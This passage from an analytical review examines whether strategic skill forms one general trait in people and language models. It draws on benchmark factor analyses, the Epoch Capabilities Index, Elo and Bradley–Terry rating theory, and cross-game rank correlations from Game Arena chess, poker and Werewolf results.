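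Forecasting skill is steadier. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 geopolitical events in a two-year tournament, and found that the same people tended to remain accurate. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock, who helped run the tournament, and Dan Gardner put the correlation between accuracy in one year and the next at about 0.65. Luck on individual questions lowers this correlation, so the underlying skill is probably more stable than that figure.

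Cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy, and so did habits such as updating forecasts often. According to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, the best forecasters saw forecasting as a skill that takes deliberate practice and constant attention to the news. None of these qualities involves outwitting an opponent, so a good forecaster need not be a good poker player. In a separate experiment, Mellers et al. (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to receive training in probability or to work in teams. Both improved accuracy, but the experiment did not test whether the forecasters also became better at bargaining or games, as claim 5 requires.

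### The same people in several games

The most direct evidence on a general trait comes from giving the same people different kinds of strategic task. Liu (2014), in *Uncover Components of Individual's Strategic IQ*, gave 72 people 33 games of three types. In the first type, a player either takes a sure payment or relies on a second player to choose sensibly. In the second, two players pick squares on a grid at the same time, each trying to land a set distance from the other. In the third, the player moves first on the same grid against a computer that always replies in its own best interest, so the player doesn't have to guess what the opponent is like.

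Earnings in the first type of game were almost unrelated to earnings on the grid, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.10. Correlations among the grid games ranged from 0.16 to 0.40. Parallel analysis kept five components, which explained 56% of the variance, though the top five components of pure noise from 72 people and 33 games would explain about a third. Liu interprets the first component as the ability to reason backwards from the end of a game, and calls it a g-factor that predicts performance in most of the games. That component is hard to regard as general in Spearman's sense, because the correlations between game types were near zero. Another component appeared to reflect people's appetite for risk, which affects earnings but isn't a skill.

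Bilancini, Boncinelli and Mattiassi (2019), in *Assessing Actual Strategic Behavior to Construct a Measure of Strategic Ability*, set out to build a "strategic quotient" comparable to IQ. Their test has ten games, including one about splitting money and one about whether to burn the bridges behind an army. They expected four abilities to matter: finding the best action in a fixed situation, allowing for the fact that others are also choosing, knowing what others want, and knowing how capable others are. The simpler games yielded four factors, as expected, which counts against claim 2, that one factor explains most of the correlation. They also held out two more complicated games to see how well the four factors predicted success in them, which is close to the test needed for claim 4. They thought the results promising but described their data as preliminary, and all the tasks were short written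 games.

Such results are hard to interpret. In *The determinants of strategic thinking in preschool children*, success at a simple solo task predicted success in a game, while success at a harder solo task did not. But the estimated effects were 0.86 and 0.23, each with a standard error of about 0.35, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

None of these researchers tested the same people on chess, poker, bargaining and forecasting. Claim 1, that strategic skill is one trait in people, has modest support among similar games and almost none across different kinds of games. People do differ reliably in some areas, such as forecasting, but the evidence in each case concerns a single skill.

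### Why the human pattern may not hold for language models

People and language models come to differ in their skills for different reasons. People specialise because practising chess, for example, leaves less time for other skills. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a study in which 24% of players who took up chess by the age of 12 reached international level, against 2% of those who started later. Years of practice in one field make a person's skills more uneven and weaken the correlations between them. A language model learns from chess commentary, negotiation manuals and political news in the same training run. Its developers can still specialise it by adding archives of games, but they can also add material on several skills at once, and a larger training budget lets them train it more on all of them.

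Models also differ in scale far more than people do. Students in a laboratory experiment have similar brain sizes and schooling, but a pool of language models can include some that took hundreds of times more computing power to train than others. This difference alone could make chess and bargaining skill correlate strongly across the pool. The correlation of 0.24 between chess and intelligence in people therefore can't be used to predict the correlation for models, and a high correlation for models would not contradict it.

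Shared training data complicates the comparison further. Developers train models on much of the same public text, and some train new models on the outputs of existing ones, so twenty models may provide much less independent evidence than twenty people with different teachers, opponents and experiences. Models may also share gaps. If the public record contains millions of chess games but few complete negotiations, every model could be worse at bargaining than at chess, and a correlation between the two skills would not show this.

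Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because a researcher can run a model through the same game thousands of times with no memory carried over between runs. Liu's participants typically made a single choice in each game, so luck and passing moods affected their scores. Repeated runs make estimates of a model's reasoning depth more precise than estimates for a person. If two games still rank models differently after that many runs, random error is no longer a good explanation.

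## The general factor in language model benchmarks, and where strategic tasks fall on it

Hundreds of language models have taken many of the same tests, so researchers have far more scores to work with than in any study of people playing several kinds of game. A model that does well on one ordinary benchmark usually does well on the others. The component these scores share is general capability, and claim 3 holds only if strategic tasks have something in common beyond it. The studies that establish this general factor include very few strategic tasks, so they leave that claim mostly untested.

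### Factor studies of ordinary benchmarks

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) used methods from intelligence research to analyze how 591 language models scored on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Half of the models had about 7 billion parameters or fewer. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human mental tests. In their final statistical model, a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a weaker factor linked the knowledge and reading tests.

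They had expected a general factor above four narrower abilities, but that model implied negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model fitted the correlations poorly. The fit became acceptable only after they added the knowledge-and-reading factor and allowed three pairs of closely related tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained.

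Nine of the 12 tests came from one multiple-choice exam, MMLU, so their shared format could account for part of the general factor. The scores contained almost no random error, with a median reliability of 0.97, so noise did not lower the correlations as it does in human test scores. The share of variance attributed to the general factor also depends on the method. With an average correlation of 0.73 among 12 tests, the largest principal component must explain at least (1 + 11 × 0.73)/12 of the variance, or 75%, about ten points more than the general factor in the paper's model.

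Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found one general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. They then adapted three tests that psychologists use to isolate particular mental abilities. In one, the model opens boxes in search of hidden tokens and should not reopen boxes it has already ruled out. Scores on the new tests correlated positively with the standard benchmarks, but the researchers conclude that the tests also measure abilities those benchmarks miss. Presentation also affected scores. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 on an image-only version of the box search, and 0.99 once the researchers added text that contained no new information. A harness that presents a game poorly could lower a model's score in the same way.

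The research group Epoch AI instead compared rankings, computing Spearman's ρ for every pair among 15 benchmarks, and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. However, some of these pairs share only five models, and Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark.

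### The Epoch Capabilities Index

These correlations are Epoch AI's reason for summarising each model with one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which predicts a model's score on a benchmark from this equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, a model two units above it scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. Epoch AI chooses the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores, which makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test. For publication, it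 rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores in a complete table. They represented capability as a single number for simplicity, while acknowledging that it does not really reduce to one. The predictions still accounted for 81% of the variation, on average, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The errors followed a pattern, though. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, a test of working out where a picture was taken. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

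Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal components analysis of the same kind of data. The largest component explained about half of the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly even. A second component was borderline under parallel analysis. It gave positive weight to tests of multi-step computer use and office work, and negative weight to tests of video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models from 2024 and 2025, which is why it is called "Claudiness".

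The way Epoch AI filled in missing scores may have made the data look simpler than they are. Where a model had no score on a benchmark, Epoch AI used the average score of the five models most like it. This probably strengthens the general component, because the filled-in scores follow the pattern in the observed ones.

### Progress over time and the structure beneath it

Krakauer tries two ways to separate the progress of models over time from the relations between skills. His data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 models had scores on all five benchmarks he relies on most.

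He first fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and kept only each model's distance from the line. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. The distances still correlated positively for all ten pairs of benchmarks, averaging 0.71, compared with 0.82 before the correction. A general factor therefore remains after accounting for the models' age.

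Krakauer also analysed each period separately. The largest component explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. He concludes that models had begun to specialise, as developers moved from making similar models bigger to trying different designs. He argues that progress over time cannot explain the fall, because there is almost no trend within a six-month period.

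But the earlier period lasted about a year, not six months, and he estimates that scores on one benchmark of competition mathematics problems rose by 34 points a year. Progress during that year could have inflated the 92%. Ceiling effects could have lowered the later figure, since he estimates that scores on MMLU level off at about 94%. With only seven models and five benchmarks, unrelated scores would produce a largest component of 58% one time in twenty, so a 15-point difference between two such small groups could easily be due to chance.

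For the period after September 2024, when reasoning models appeared, the figure is 64% on a set of four benchmarks. Krakauer suggests that a new dimension was emerging that separates depth of search from breadth of recall. This would matter for games like chess, which depend on search. But the figure comes from four models, and he says he cannot confirm it statistically.

### Why the number of factors differs

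The studies disagree about how many factors there are:

| Study | Models | Tests | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general (65.6%), plus one for knowledge and reading |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One (90%, or 77% with the trend over time removed) |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | One (about half), plus one on the borderline |
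| Zhu | 96 | 12 | One by parallel analysis, though three predict hidden scores better |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Five |

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a factor. A test of fit is stricter than parallel analysis because it requires the proposed factors to reproduce the correlations closely. This is why Ilić and Gignac needed a second factor after parallel analysis had indicated only one. Sample size also contributes to the disagreement, since Kearns had by far the most models.

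The choice of tests matters at least as much. A factor can appear only if several tests share it. Epoch AI's data include several tests of computer use, so they can show an agentic component. Ilić and Gignac had no such tests, so their analysis could not have found this component however many models they included.

Adding people to the pool raises the number of factors further. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can produce both orderings, so a 2026 extension of Epoch AI's index gives every test-taker, human or model, four abilities instead of one. Because only 6% of the table of scores was filled, repeated runs at first produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as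 good as average people at everything and that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last.

The researchers labelled the four abilities fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question sets. Four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than one did. None of the four corresponds to strategic skill, but this is weak evidence against a strategic factor unless the benchmarks included enough strategic tasks to produce one.

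### Whether the factor reflects shared training data

Krakauer raises an objection that applies to all these studies. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text and tune them to do well on the same known benchmarks, so the scores might correlate because of this shared training rather than a common ability.

However, data that every model shares equally cannot explain why some models beat others. A correlation across models requires the models to differ, for example in size or amount of training. Ilić and Gignac found that a model's general factor score correlated at 0.54 with its number of parameters. But shared data could still determine which skills rise together. If the training data contains text about law, chemistry and chess in roughly fixed proportions, a model that learns more from it will improve at all three, even if the skills have nothing else in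 common. This is Thomson's overlap account, with pieces of training text in place of small abilities. The general factor would be a real statistical pattern, but it would measure how much a model had learned from the shared data.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, skills are separate, and developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. Claim 5, that improving one strategic skill improves the others, is plausible in the deep world but false in the contingent one. Epoch AI takes the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

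Epoch AI proposes to test this with an unusual benchmark that is absent from the training data, to see whether scores on it still follow general capability. This is difficult because outsiders do not know what the training data contain, but Epoch AI's own *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) comes close to meeting the conditions. It asks for the best move in positions from a variant of a well-known game, and Epoch AI keeps the game's identity secret so that developers cannot prepare for it. If scores on these puzzles follow the index as closely as scores on published tests do, shared preparation for benchmarks becomes a less likely explanation.

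Results from an obscure board game, Earthborne Rangers, initially favoured the contingent view. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that leading models had improved only modestly at the game over the previous year and did not improve with repeated play. Epoch AI concluded that models were still limited by what their training covered. Within months, frontier models were scoring above the median human player and some were learning from repeated play, so the limit did not last.

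The general factor may partly reflect which benchmarks people choose. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that people design and use benchmarks on which current models score differently, so the tests change as the models do. If benchmark designers have mostly chosen mathematics, coding and science, a model's general score will mostly reflect those subjects, and scores on a game may correlate weakly with it because the game lies outside them.

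### Where games fall in the index

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, with ECI scores for 264 models. At least four are games or puzzles from games: Chess Puzzles, Mystery Game Puzzles, Earthborne Rangers and BALROG, a set of single-player video games scored by how far the model gets. An earlier version of the index also included tasks from Factorio, a game about building factories.

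BALROG and Factorio are the only game benchmarks in the published lists of component weights. BALROG's weight on the general component is 0.27, tied for fourth among all the benchmarks; the highest is 0.30. Skill at its games therefore goes with general capability about as closely as skill at science questions or programming does. Factorio is not among the 12 benchmarks with the largest weights on the general component, so its weight there is at most 0.19. Its main weight, 0.33, is on the Claudiness component, alongside office tasks and computer use. BALROG is not among the main benchmarks on that component, so the two do not form a group of their own, but two tests are too few to show that games in general do not.

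The chess test is a better example of calculation. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) presents 100 positions and gives credit only for the move that the chess engine Stockfish judges best. The test measures one part of chess skill, since a real game also requires choosing among several reasonable moves for dozens of turns. Epoch AI gave five human players 20 of the puzzles each. A player rated 2400 and one rated 2035 both solved 75%, while a player rated 2265 solved 50%. With so few puzzles, much of the mismatch between ratings and scores is probably luck.

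*A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks* examines which other tests the chess puzzles resemble. The analysis converts each model's scores to standard deviations above or below the benchmark's average, and treats two benchmarks as close if models have similar standings on both. Three clustering methods, applied to 27 benchmarks, all grouped chess puzzles with SWE-bench Verified, command-line tasks and simulated professional work, not with competition mathematics. The essay attributes this grouping to the many steps of reasoning that all of these tests require.

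This grouping may be an artefact of which models took which tests. A model's standing depends on the other models in the pool, so benchmarks run on similar pools will tend to look alike. The first version of the analysis clearly had this problem, since it grouped benchmarks by release date. The revised version compares only models that took both tests, but it still measures each model's standing against all the models that took each test. The essay describes the result as a rough first pass, and for many pairs of benchmarks only a few models had taken both.

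Earthborne Rangers tests planning over a much longer horizon. The player builds a deck, explores a wilderness and pursues up to 21 objectives, and one playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* charts each model's score against the score that the index predicts. The difference between the two, called the residual, measures how much better or worse a model plays than its general capability implies.

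A residual can have causes unrelated to strategic skill. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out, its score jumped, partly because it had worked out how to use one card to skip much of the game's planning. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI then banned the card so the test would again measure play across the whole game. Discovering the trick took some ingenuity, but the trick would not help a model at chess or bargaining.

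### What so few games leave undecided

Claim 3 would be supported only if models' residuals on different games correlated, and none of the studies above checks whether they do. Such a check should use an index refitted without the games, because Epoch AI accepts models with as few as four benchmark scores. If two of those come from games, the games largely determine the capability estimate that is supposed to be independent of them.

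Counting factors in the existing data would not answer the question either, because it could miss a substantial strategic trait. Suppose general capability accounts for half the variance in each of the 59 benchmarks, and a shared strategic skill accounts for another fifth of the variance in each of the four games. Any two games would then correlate at 0.7, and any other pair of benchmarks at 0.5. The strategic factor would have an eigenvalue of only about 1.1. Even if all 264 models had taken all 59 tests, chance alone would produce a second eigenvalue of about 2, so parallel analysis would discard the strategic factor as noise. The index would need roughly ten such games for parallel analysis to detect it.

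Claim 2 is in a similar position. One factor may explain most of the correlation among 59 benchmarks, but almost all of those correlations are between tests of mathematics, coding, science and office work, so they don't show whether chess, poker and bargaining would need one dimension or three. *GENSTRAT* corrects for general capability, but only within its own family of card games.

The index also leaves out the most clearly strategic tasks. Epoch AI excludes Elo-style ratings, the usual way of scoring matches between models, because the index uses only scores between 0 and 1. None of the index's four games involves an opponent who adapts to the model's play, and the index barely tests opponent modelling or persuasion. Evidence about those skills has to come mainly from head-to-head games.

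## Why a rating earned in one game does not predict skill in another

Head-to-head games between models usually produce a table of ratings, most often on the scale Arpad Elo devised for chess. A rating predicts results fairly well within the game and group of players that produced it, but not in other games. This is partly because the number has meaning only within that game and group, and partly because the skill behind it may not carry over. Researchers can avoid the first problem by comparing rankings instead of ratings, but only results from other games can show whether the skill carries over.

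### What an Elo rating predicts

Elo's formula turns the gap between two ratings, R_A and R_B, into the score that player A should expect against player B, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

If A is rated 200 points above the opponent, A's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 76%. In a game with many draws, A could reach that score with 52 wins and 48 draws in 100 games.

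The Bradley–Terry model, which underlies most AI leaderboards, makes the same prediction in another form. Each player has a strength γ, and A beats B with probability γ_A/(γ_A + γ_B). An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of that strength, so a 200-point lead makes A √10, or 3.16, times as strong as B, and A's chance of winning is again 3.16/4.16, or 0.76. If Ann leads Bob by 200 points and Bob leads Carol by 200, the model puts the odds of Ann beating Carol at 3.16 × 3.16, or 10 to 1, even if the two have never met. This lets a leaderboard rank players from a fraction of the possible matches, but only if rating gaps really do add up this way.

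Elo's own method changes each player's rating after every game by K × (result − expected score), where K is a constant such as 32. With K = 32, a favourite with a 200-point lead gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat, and the opponent's rating changes by the opposite amount. Points only pass from one player to another, so if every player in the pool improved equally, the ratings would stay the same.

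The formula uses only the gap between two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating changes no prediction, and the zero point is a convention. The per-game tables in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* give 0 to the weakest model in each game, which in chess is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the top chess rating, 1,648, which means it is 1,648 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A club player with 1,648 points from a chess federation earned them against different opponents, and nobody can compare the two numbers until some of the models play some of the federation's players.

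### Why 200 points mean different things in different games

The distance from the top of a table to the bottom varies enormously between games. These are the figures for November 2026, with 39 models in most games, 37 in Word Association and 28 in poker:

| Game | Best model's lead over the worst (Elo points) | Approximate predicted odds of the best beating the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1,648 | 13,000 to 1 |
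| Checkers | 1,375 | 2,700 to 1 |
| Lines of Action (connecting one's pieces on a board) | 1,274 | 1,500 to 1 |
| Four in a Row | 995 | 306 to 1 |
| Dots and Boxes | 907 | 185 to 1 |
| Word Association (giving a teammate one-word clues) | 706 | 58 to 1 |
| Dark Hex (building a path on a partly hidden board) | 544 | 23 to 1 |
| Coin Game (collecting coins with a silent teammate) | 514 | 19 to 1 |
| Poker | 439 | 13 to 1 |
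| Bargaining | 317 | 6 to 1 |

A 200-point lead is an eighth of the range of ratings in chess but nearly two-thirds of the range in bargaining. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has almost the same rating in bargaining (246) as in Dark Hex (241), but it ranks fourth in bargaining and eighteenth in Dark Hex.

The spread of ratings in a game depends on how much luck a match involves as well as on how much the players differ in skill, so a wider spread in chess than in bargaining doesn't show that models differ more in chess skill. If the better of two players wins 60% of single games, the gap between their ratings is about 70 points. If they play best-of-three matches instead, the better player wins 65% of the matches and the gap becomes 106 points. In matches of 101 games it would be about 670 points, with no change in either player's skill. A poker match in these tables lasts 100 hands, and shorter matches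 would probably have produced smaller gaps.

Perfect play also limits how far ratings can spread. Computers have shown that checkers is a draw if neither side errs, so two perfect players would have equal ratings even if they chose their moves in very different ways. Lewis's essay *General capability* describes something similar among the best chess engines, which make so few mistakes that they would draw endlessly from the normal starting position. Tournament organisers therefore start engine games from unbalanced positions, and Lewis asks whether the engines are then still playing chess.

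Dividing each game's ratings by their spread does not reliably make them comparable across games, because the spread depends on who is in the pool. Leaving out the four weakest chess models would cut the range by about 435 points without changing how well any of the others play. Rankings avoid this problem but ignore the size of the gaps between ratings.

Within one game, the rating scale is more solid than most measures of AI. Lewis points out that doubling a player's Bradley–Terry strength doubles its odds against every opponent, and that being good at a game is nearly the same thing as winning it. Outside games, scoring higher than a rival and being better at the task are different things. A model that outscores another on a coding test 999 times in 1,000 has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but that does not make it 1,000 times better at coding.

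### Players who beat each other in a circle

A single number per player cannot represent a cycle of wins. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) uses rock-paper-scissors as its example. If one player always plays rock, another paper and the third scissors, each always beats one rival and loses to the other. Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts an even contest in every pairing, even though each result is certain.

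Ratings reflect only totals. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that, once the ratings settle, each player's total predicted score equals its total actual score. Many different patterns of wins produce the same totals. They also show that ratings can reproduce the results if and only if, for every three players, the point gaps implied by their head-to-head results add up to zero around the circle. For example, if A leads B by 200, B leads C by 200 and C trails A by 400, the sum is zero and ratings can fit the results. If instead A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 76% of the time, each gap is 200, the sum is 600, and no set of ratings can fit.

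Cycles also occur among serious players. Balduzzi and colleagues analysed results from eight Go programs, including two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one guided by a network that evaluates positions and the other by a network that proposes moves. The first version beat the second 70% of the time, the second always beat a program called Zen, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo ratings favoured the wrong program in two of the three pairings.

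The researchers then gave each player two more numbers, a and b, and added the term a_i·b_j − b_i·a_j to the gap between players i and j. If a and b are coordinates, three players spaced evenly around a circle each get the same advantage over the next. The formula now gave the right favourite in all three pairings. The better fit alone proves little, because a formula with more adjustable numbers always fits known results more closely, but no single number per player could have given all three favourites correctly.

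How reliable a rating is probably depends on the level of play. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) argues that many real games, including tic-tac-toe, chess, Go and the computer game StarCraft II, have the shape of a spinning top. Height represents overall strength, and width represents how far strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The top is widest in the middle and narrows towards perfect play. On this account, ratings are reliable for comparing a beginner with an expert but less so for ranking players of similar, middling strength, which is often what people want from a leaderboard.

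### How the pool changes a rating

If results contain cycles, a player's rating depends on which opponents are present. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, so all three have equal ratings. If an exact copy of C is added, B has two opponents that it nearly always beats, and A has two that it nearly always loses to. If every pair plays equally often, the fitted ratings put B about 90 points above the two Cs and A about 90 below them. These ratings predict that B will beat A 74% of the time, but A beats B 99% of the time.

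Near-copies are common among language models because developers release several versions of each. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judge the answers of 17 models, including itself, to 500 written prompts. They warn that it may have favoured its own answers. In their analysis, the three top models gained most from comparisons with models of their own family. They speculate that developers choose which models to release partly by how well they compare with earlier or smaller ones.

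The choice of tasks can distort ratings in the same way. Liu and colleagues added copies of prompts on which the top model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. With 250 copies added, its Elo rank fell sharply, though the model had not changed. They also simulated developers who kept releasing whichever new model would get the highest Elo rating. These developers kept improving the skill that the initial prompts tested most and neglected the rest. Real developers who optimised for a leaderboard made mostly of board games might also produce specialists, which would weaken any correlation between skill at board games and skill at bargaining.

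Balduzzi and colleagues proposed one remedy, Nash averaging, which measures each player against a mixture of opponents that no other mixture can beat on average. Copies share one player's weight in the mixture, so adding a second C leaves all the players equal. On 54 Atari video games, the best programs beat the human player when every game counted equally, but the human tied for first under Nash averaging. Liu and colleagues extended the method to comparisons in which a prompt and two models all vary, and their version kept Gemini 1.5 Pro in first place with up to 500 added copies.

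*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) argues that Nash averaging may judge players on only a few tasks even when far more data are available. More importantly for measuring a general trait, Nash averaging only reweights existing results, and no weighting can make chess results evidence of bargaining skill.

### Programs that play only one game

The skill itself may not carry over at all. Specialist chess engines such as Stockfish, for example, cannot negotiate.

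A newer example is Ataraxos, a program for Stratego, a board war game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1, although Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and the program could not adapt to him. This 85% score corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points, though 20 games give only a rough estimate.

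Ataraxos, a Stratego program, has counterparts to two skills that people associate with strategy. It calculates by playing out candidate moves before choosing one, and it uses a separate belief network to infer the opponent's hidden pieces. This inference resembles opponent modelling, but the network learned only what moves reveal about Stratego pieces. The program trained on 163 million games against itself, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). That training would not help it judge whether a seller is bluffing about a price.

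The training method carried over to other games. Sokota and colleagues used it to build programs that set new records in Barrage Stratego, a version with eight pieces a side; Hanabi, a cooperative card game; and dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which one player faces two. They built a separate program for each game, even for Barrage, a close variant of Stratego. One method can therefore produce strong players of many games without any of those players having a general skill. The method also needs a fast, accurate simulator of the game, which is hard to build for a negotiation between people.

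Stockfish and Ataraxos are each superhuman at one game without broad strategic ability, so superhuman strength in one game does not require it. This does not settle whether language models that are better at one game tend to be better at others, since they learn from text on many subjects and can attempt any game described in text. To find out, we need to compare the same models across several games.

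### What the Unified Leaderboard assumes

Game Arena tests the same models on ten games and gives each model one rating in its Unified Leaderboard. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* describes the method, which records each match once, as 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw or 0 for a loss. Each record's weight is 1 divided by the number of records for its game, so the 28,326 bargaining matches count as much in total as the 8,838 chess matches. The software then fits Bradley–Terry strengths to all the weighted records together and converts them to the Elo scale.

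Turning every game into wins and losses hides joint gains in bargaining, where a good deal can leave both sides better off. In these records one side's score is always 1 minus the other's, so both sides can never do well. Weighting every game equally also favours the most common kind of game. Five of the ten are board games with perfect information, so they receive half the total weight. Weighting categories of game equally instead changed the order of 30 of the 741 pairs of models.

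The combined rating is useful as an index, but its predictions for particular games can be far off. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest combined rating, at 424 points, and GPT-6 Luna has the lowest, at 78, which implies that Carbon should score 88% against Luna in any of the games. Their ratings in the individual games imply 99.9% at chess and 37% at Dots and Boxes, where Carbon is the weakest of all 39 models.

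These two errors have different causes. A single trait could still explain why chess separates the two models so much more sharply than the leaderboard does, if each game had its own scale:

probability that i beats j in game g = σ(α_g(θ_i − θ_j))

Here θ is a model's single strategic ability, α_g is how sharply game g separates strong players from weak ones, and σ is the S-shaped curve from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Unified Leaderboard in effect gives every game the same α. A larger α for chess would correct the first prediction, but no positive α can make the weaker model the favourite, so differences in α cannot explain the Dots and Boxes result. Carbon does worse there than any single ability would predict, although we cannot tell from a rating whether a model lost through poor strategy or, for instance, trouble with the format.

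The leaderboard's ratings also depend on which models are in the pool. Between the first release, with 23 models, and the November table, with 39, GPT-5.5's rating fell by 27 points, although the model had not changed. The researchers hold the average rating of the 15 unchanged models fixed, so GPT-5.5 fell relative to the others in that group, and by more than the stated margins of error. If a single strength determined every result, adding opponents would make the ratings more precise without moving any of them this far. Still, none of the 15 moved more than one place in the order of that group.

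A simulation in the same paper points to the cause. The researchers removed each model in turn and re-entered it as a newcomer, with results drawn from the per-game ratings. The top three models came back 61 to 71 points below their real ratings because the scheduling software had given them a larger share of matches against close opponents. According to the paper, one rating cannot match strengths that differ from game to game, so the rating a model gets depends on which matches it plays.

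*Schedule, Rank, Profile* acknowledges that the leaderboard assumes one transitive strength can summarise performance across games. The calculation would return one number per model even if the ten games had nothing in common, so the existence of such a leaderboard is not evidence of a single trait. A program that won every chess match and lost every match at the other nine games would get the same rating as a model that won one match in ten at every game, if both faced the same opponents equally often. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) points out that Elo is calculated directly from who beat whom and has no term for the task.

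The stability of the combined ranking is only slightly better evidence. When the researchers left out any one of the ten games, at least 96% of the pairs of models stayed in the same order. But an average of ten scores always resembles the average of nine of them, and about 90% of pairs would keep their order even if the ten games were unrelated. The extra agreement suggests the games share something, but comparing the separate rankings directly is a much better way to find out how much.

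## Whether model rankings agree from one game to another

Claim 1 is that model rankings correlate positively across strategic tasks. Testing it requires the same models to play several games, as they did in two Game Arena studies from late 2026 and in a separate study of social games. Agreement between games ranges from almost none to strong, depending on the games and models.

### Chess, poker and Werewolf

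For the September 2026 Game Arena study, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues chose models from five companies that were leading as of February 2026. Each pair played 40 games of chess, with each model playing White in half of them. On every turn, a model received the position and the earlier moves as text but no list of legal moves, and it lost the game if it failed four times to give a legal move.

Each pair also played 20,000 hands of two-player Texas hold'em. To reduce the effect of luck, the software dealt every set of cards twice, and the players swapped seats and cards the second time. The score is the number of big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) won per 100 hands. In Werewolf, eight models played about 31,000 games, and the scoring method separates a model's skill from the luck of its assigned role.

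Ten models played both chess and poker:

| Model | Chess rating (rank) | Poker score (rank) | Werewolf rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 (1) | −15.2 (8) | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 (2) | +5.5 (6) | 2 |
| o3 | 1009 (3) | +29.7 (2) | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 (4) | +46.6 (1) | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 773 (5) | +27.1 (3) | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 (6) | −19.2 (9) | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 (7) | −94.9 (10) | 8 |
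| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 (8) | +17.6 (4) | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 (9) | +12.8 (5) | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 (10) | −10.1 (7) | – |

Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker, where GPT-5.2 won the most. Across ten models, the Spearman correlation between chess and poker ranks is 0.16 (the squared rank differences add up to 138, so ρ = 1 − 828/990). For the eight models with Werewolf results, the correlation is 0.62 between chess and Werewolf and 0.21 between poker and Werewolf.

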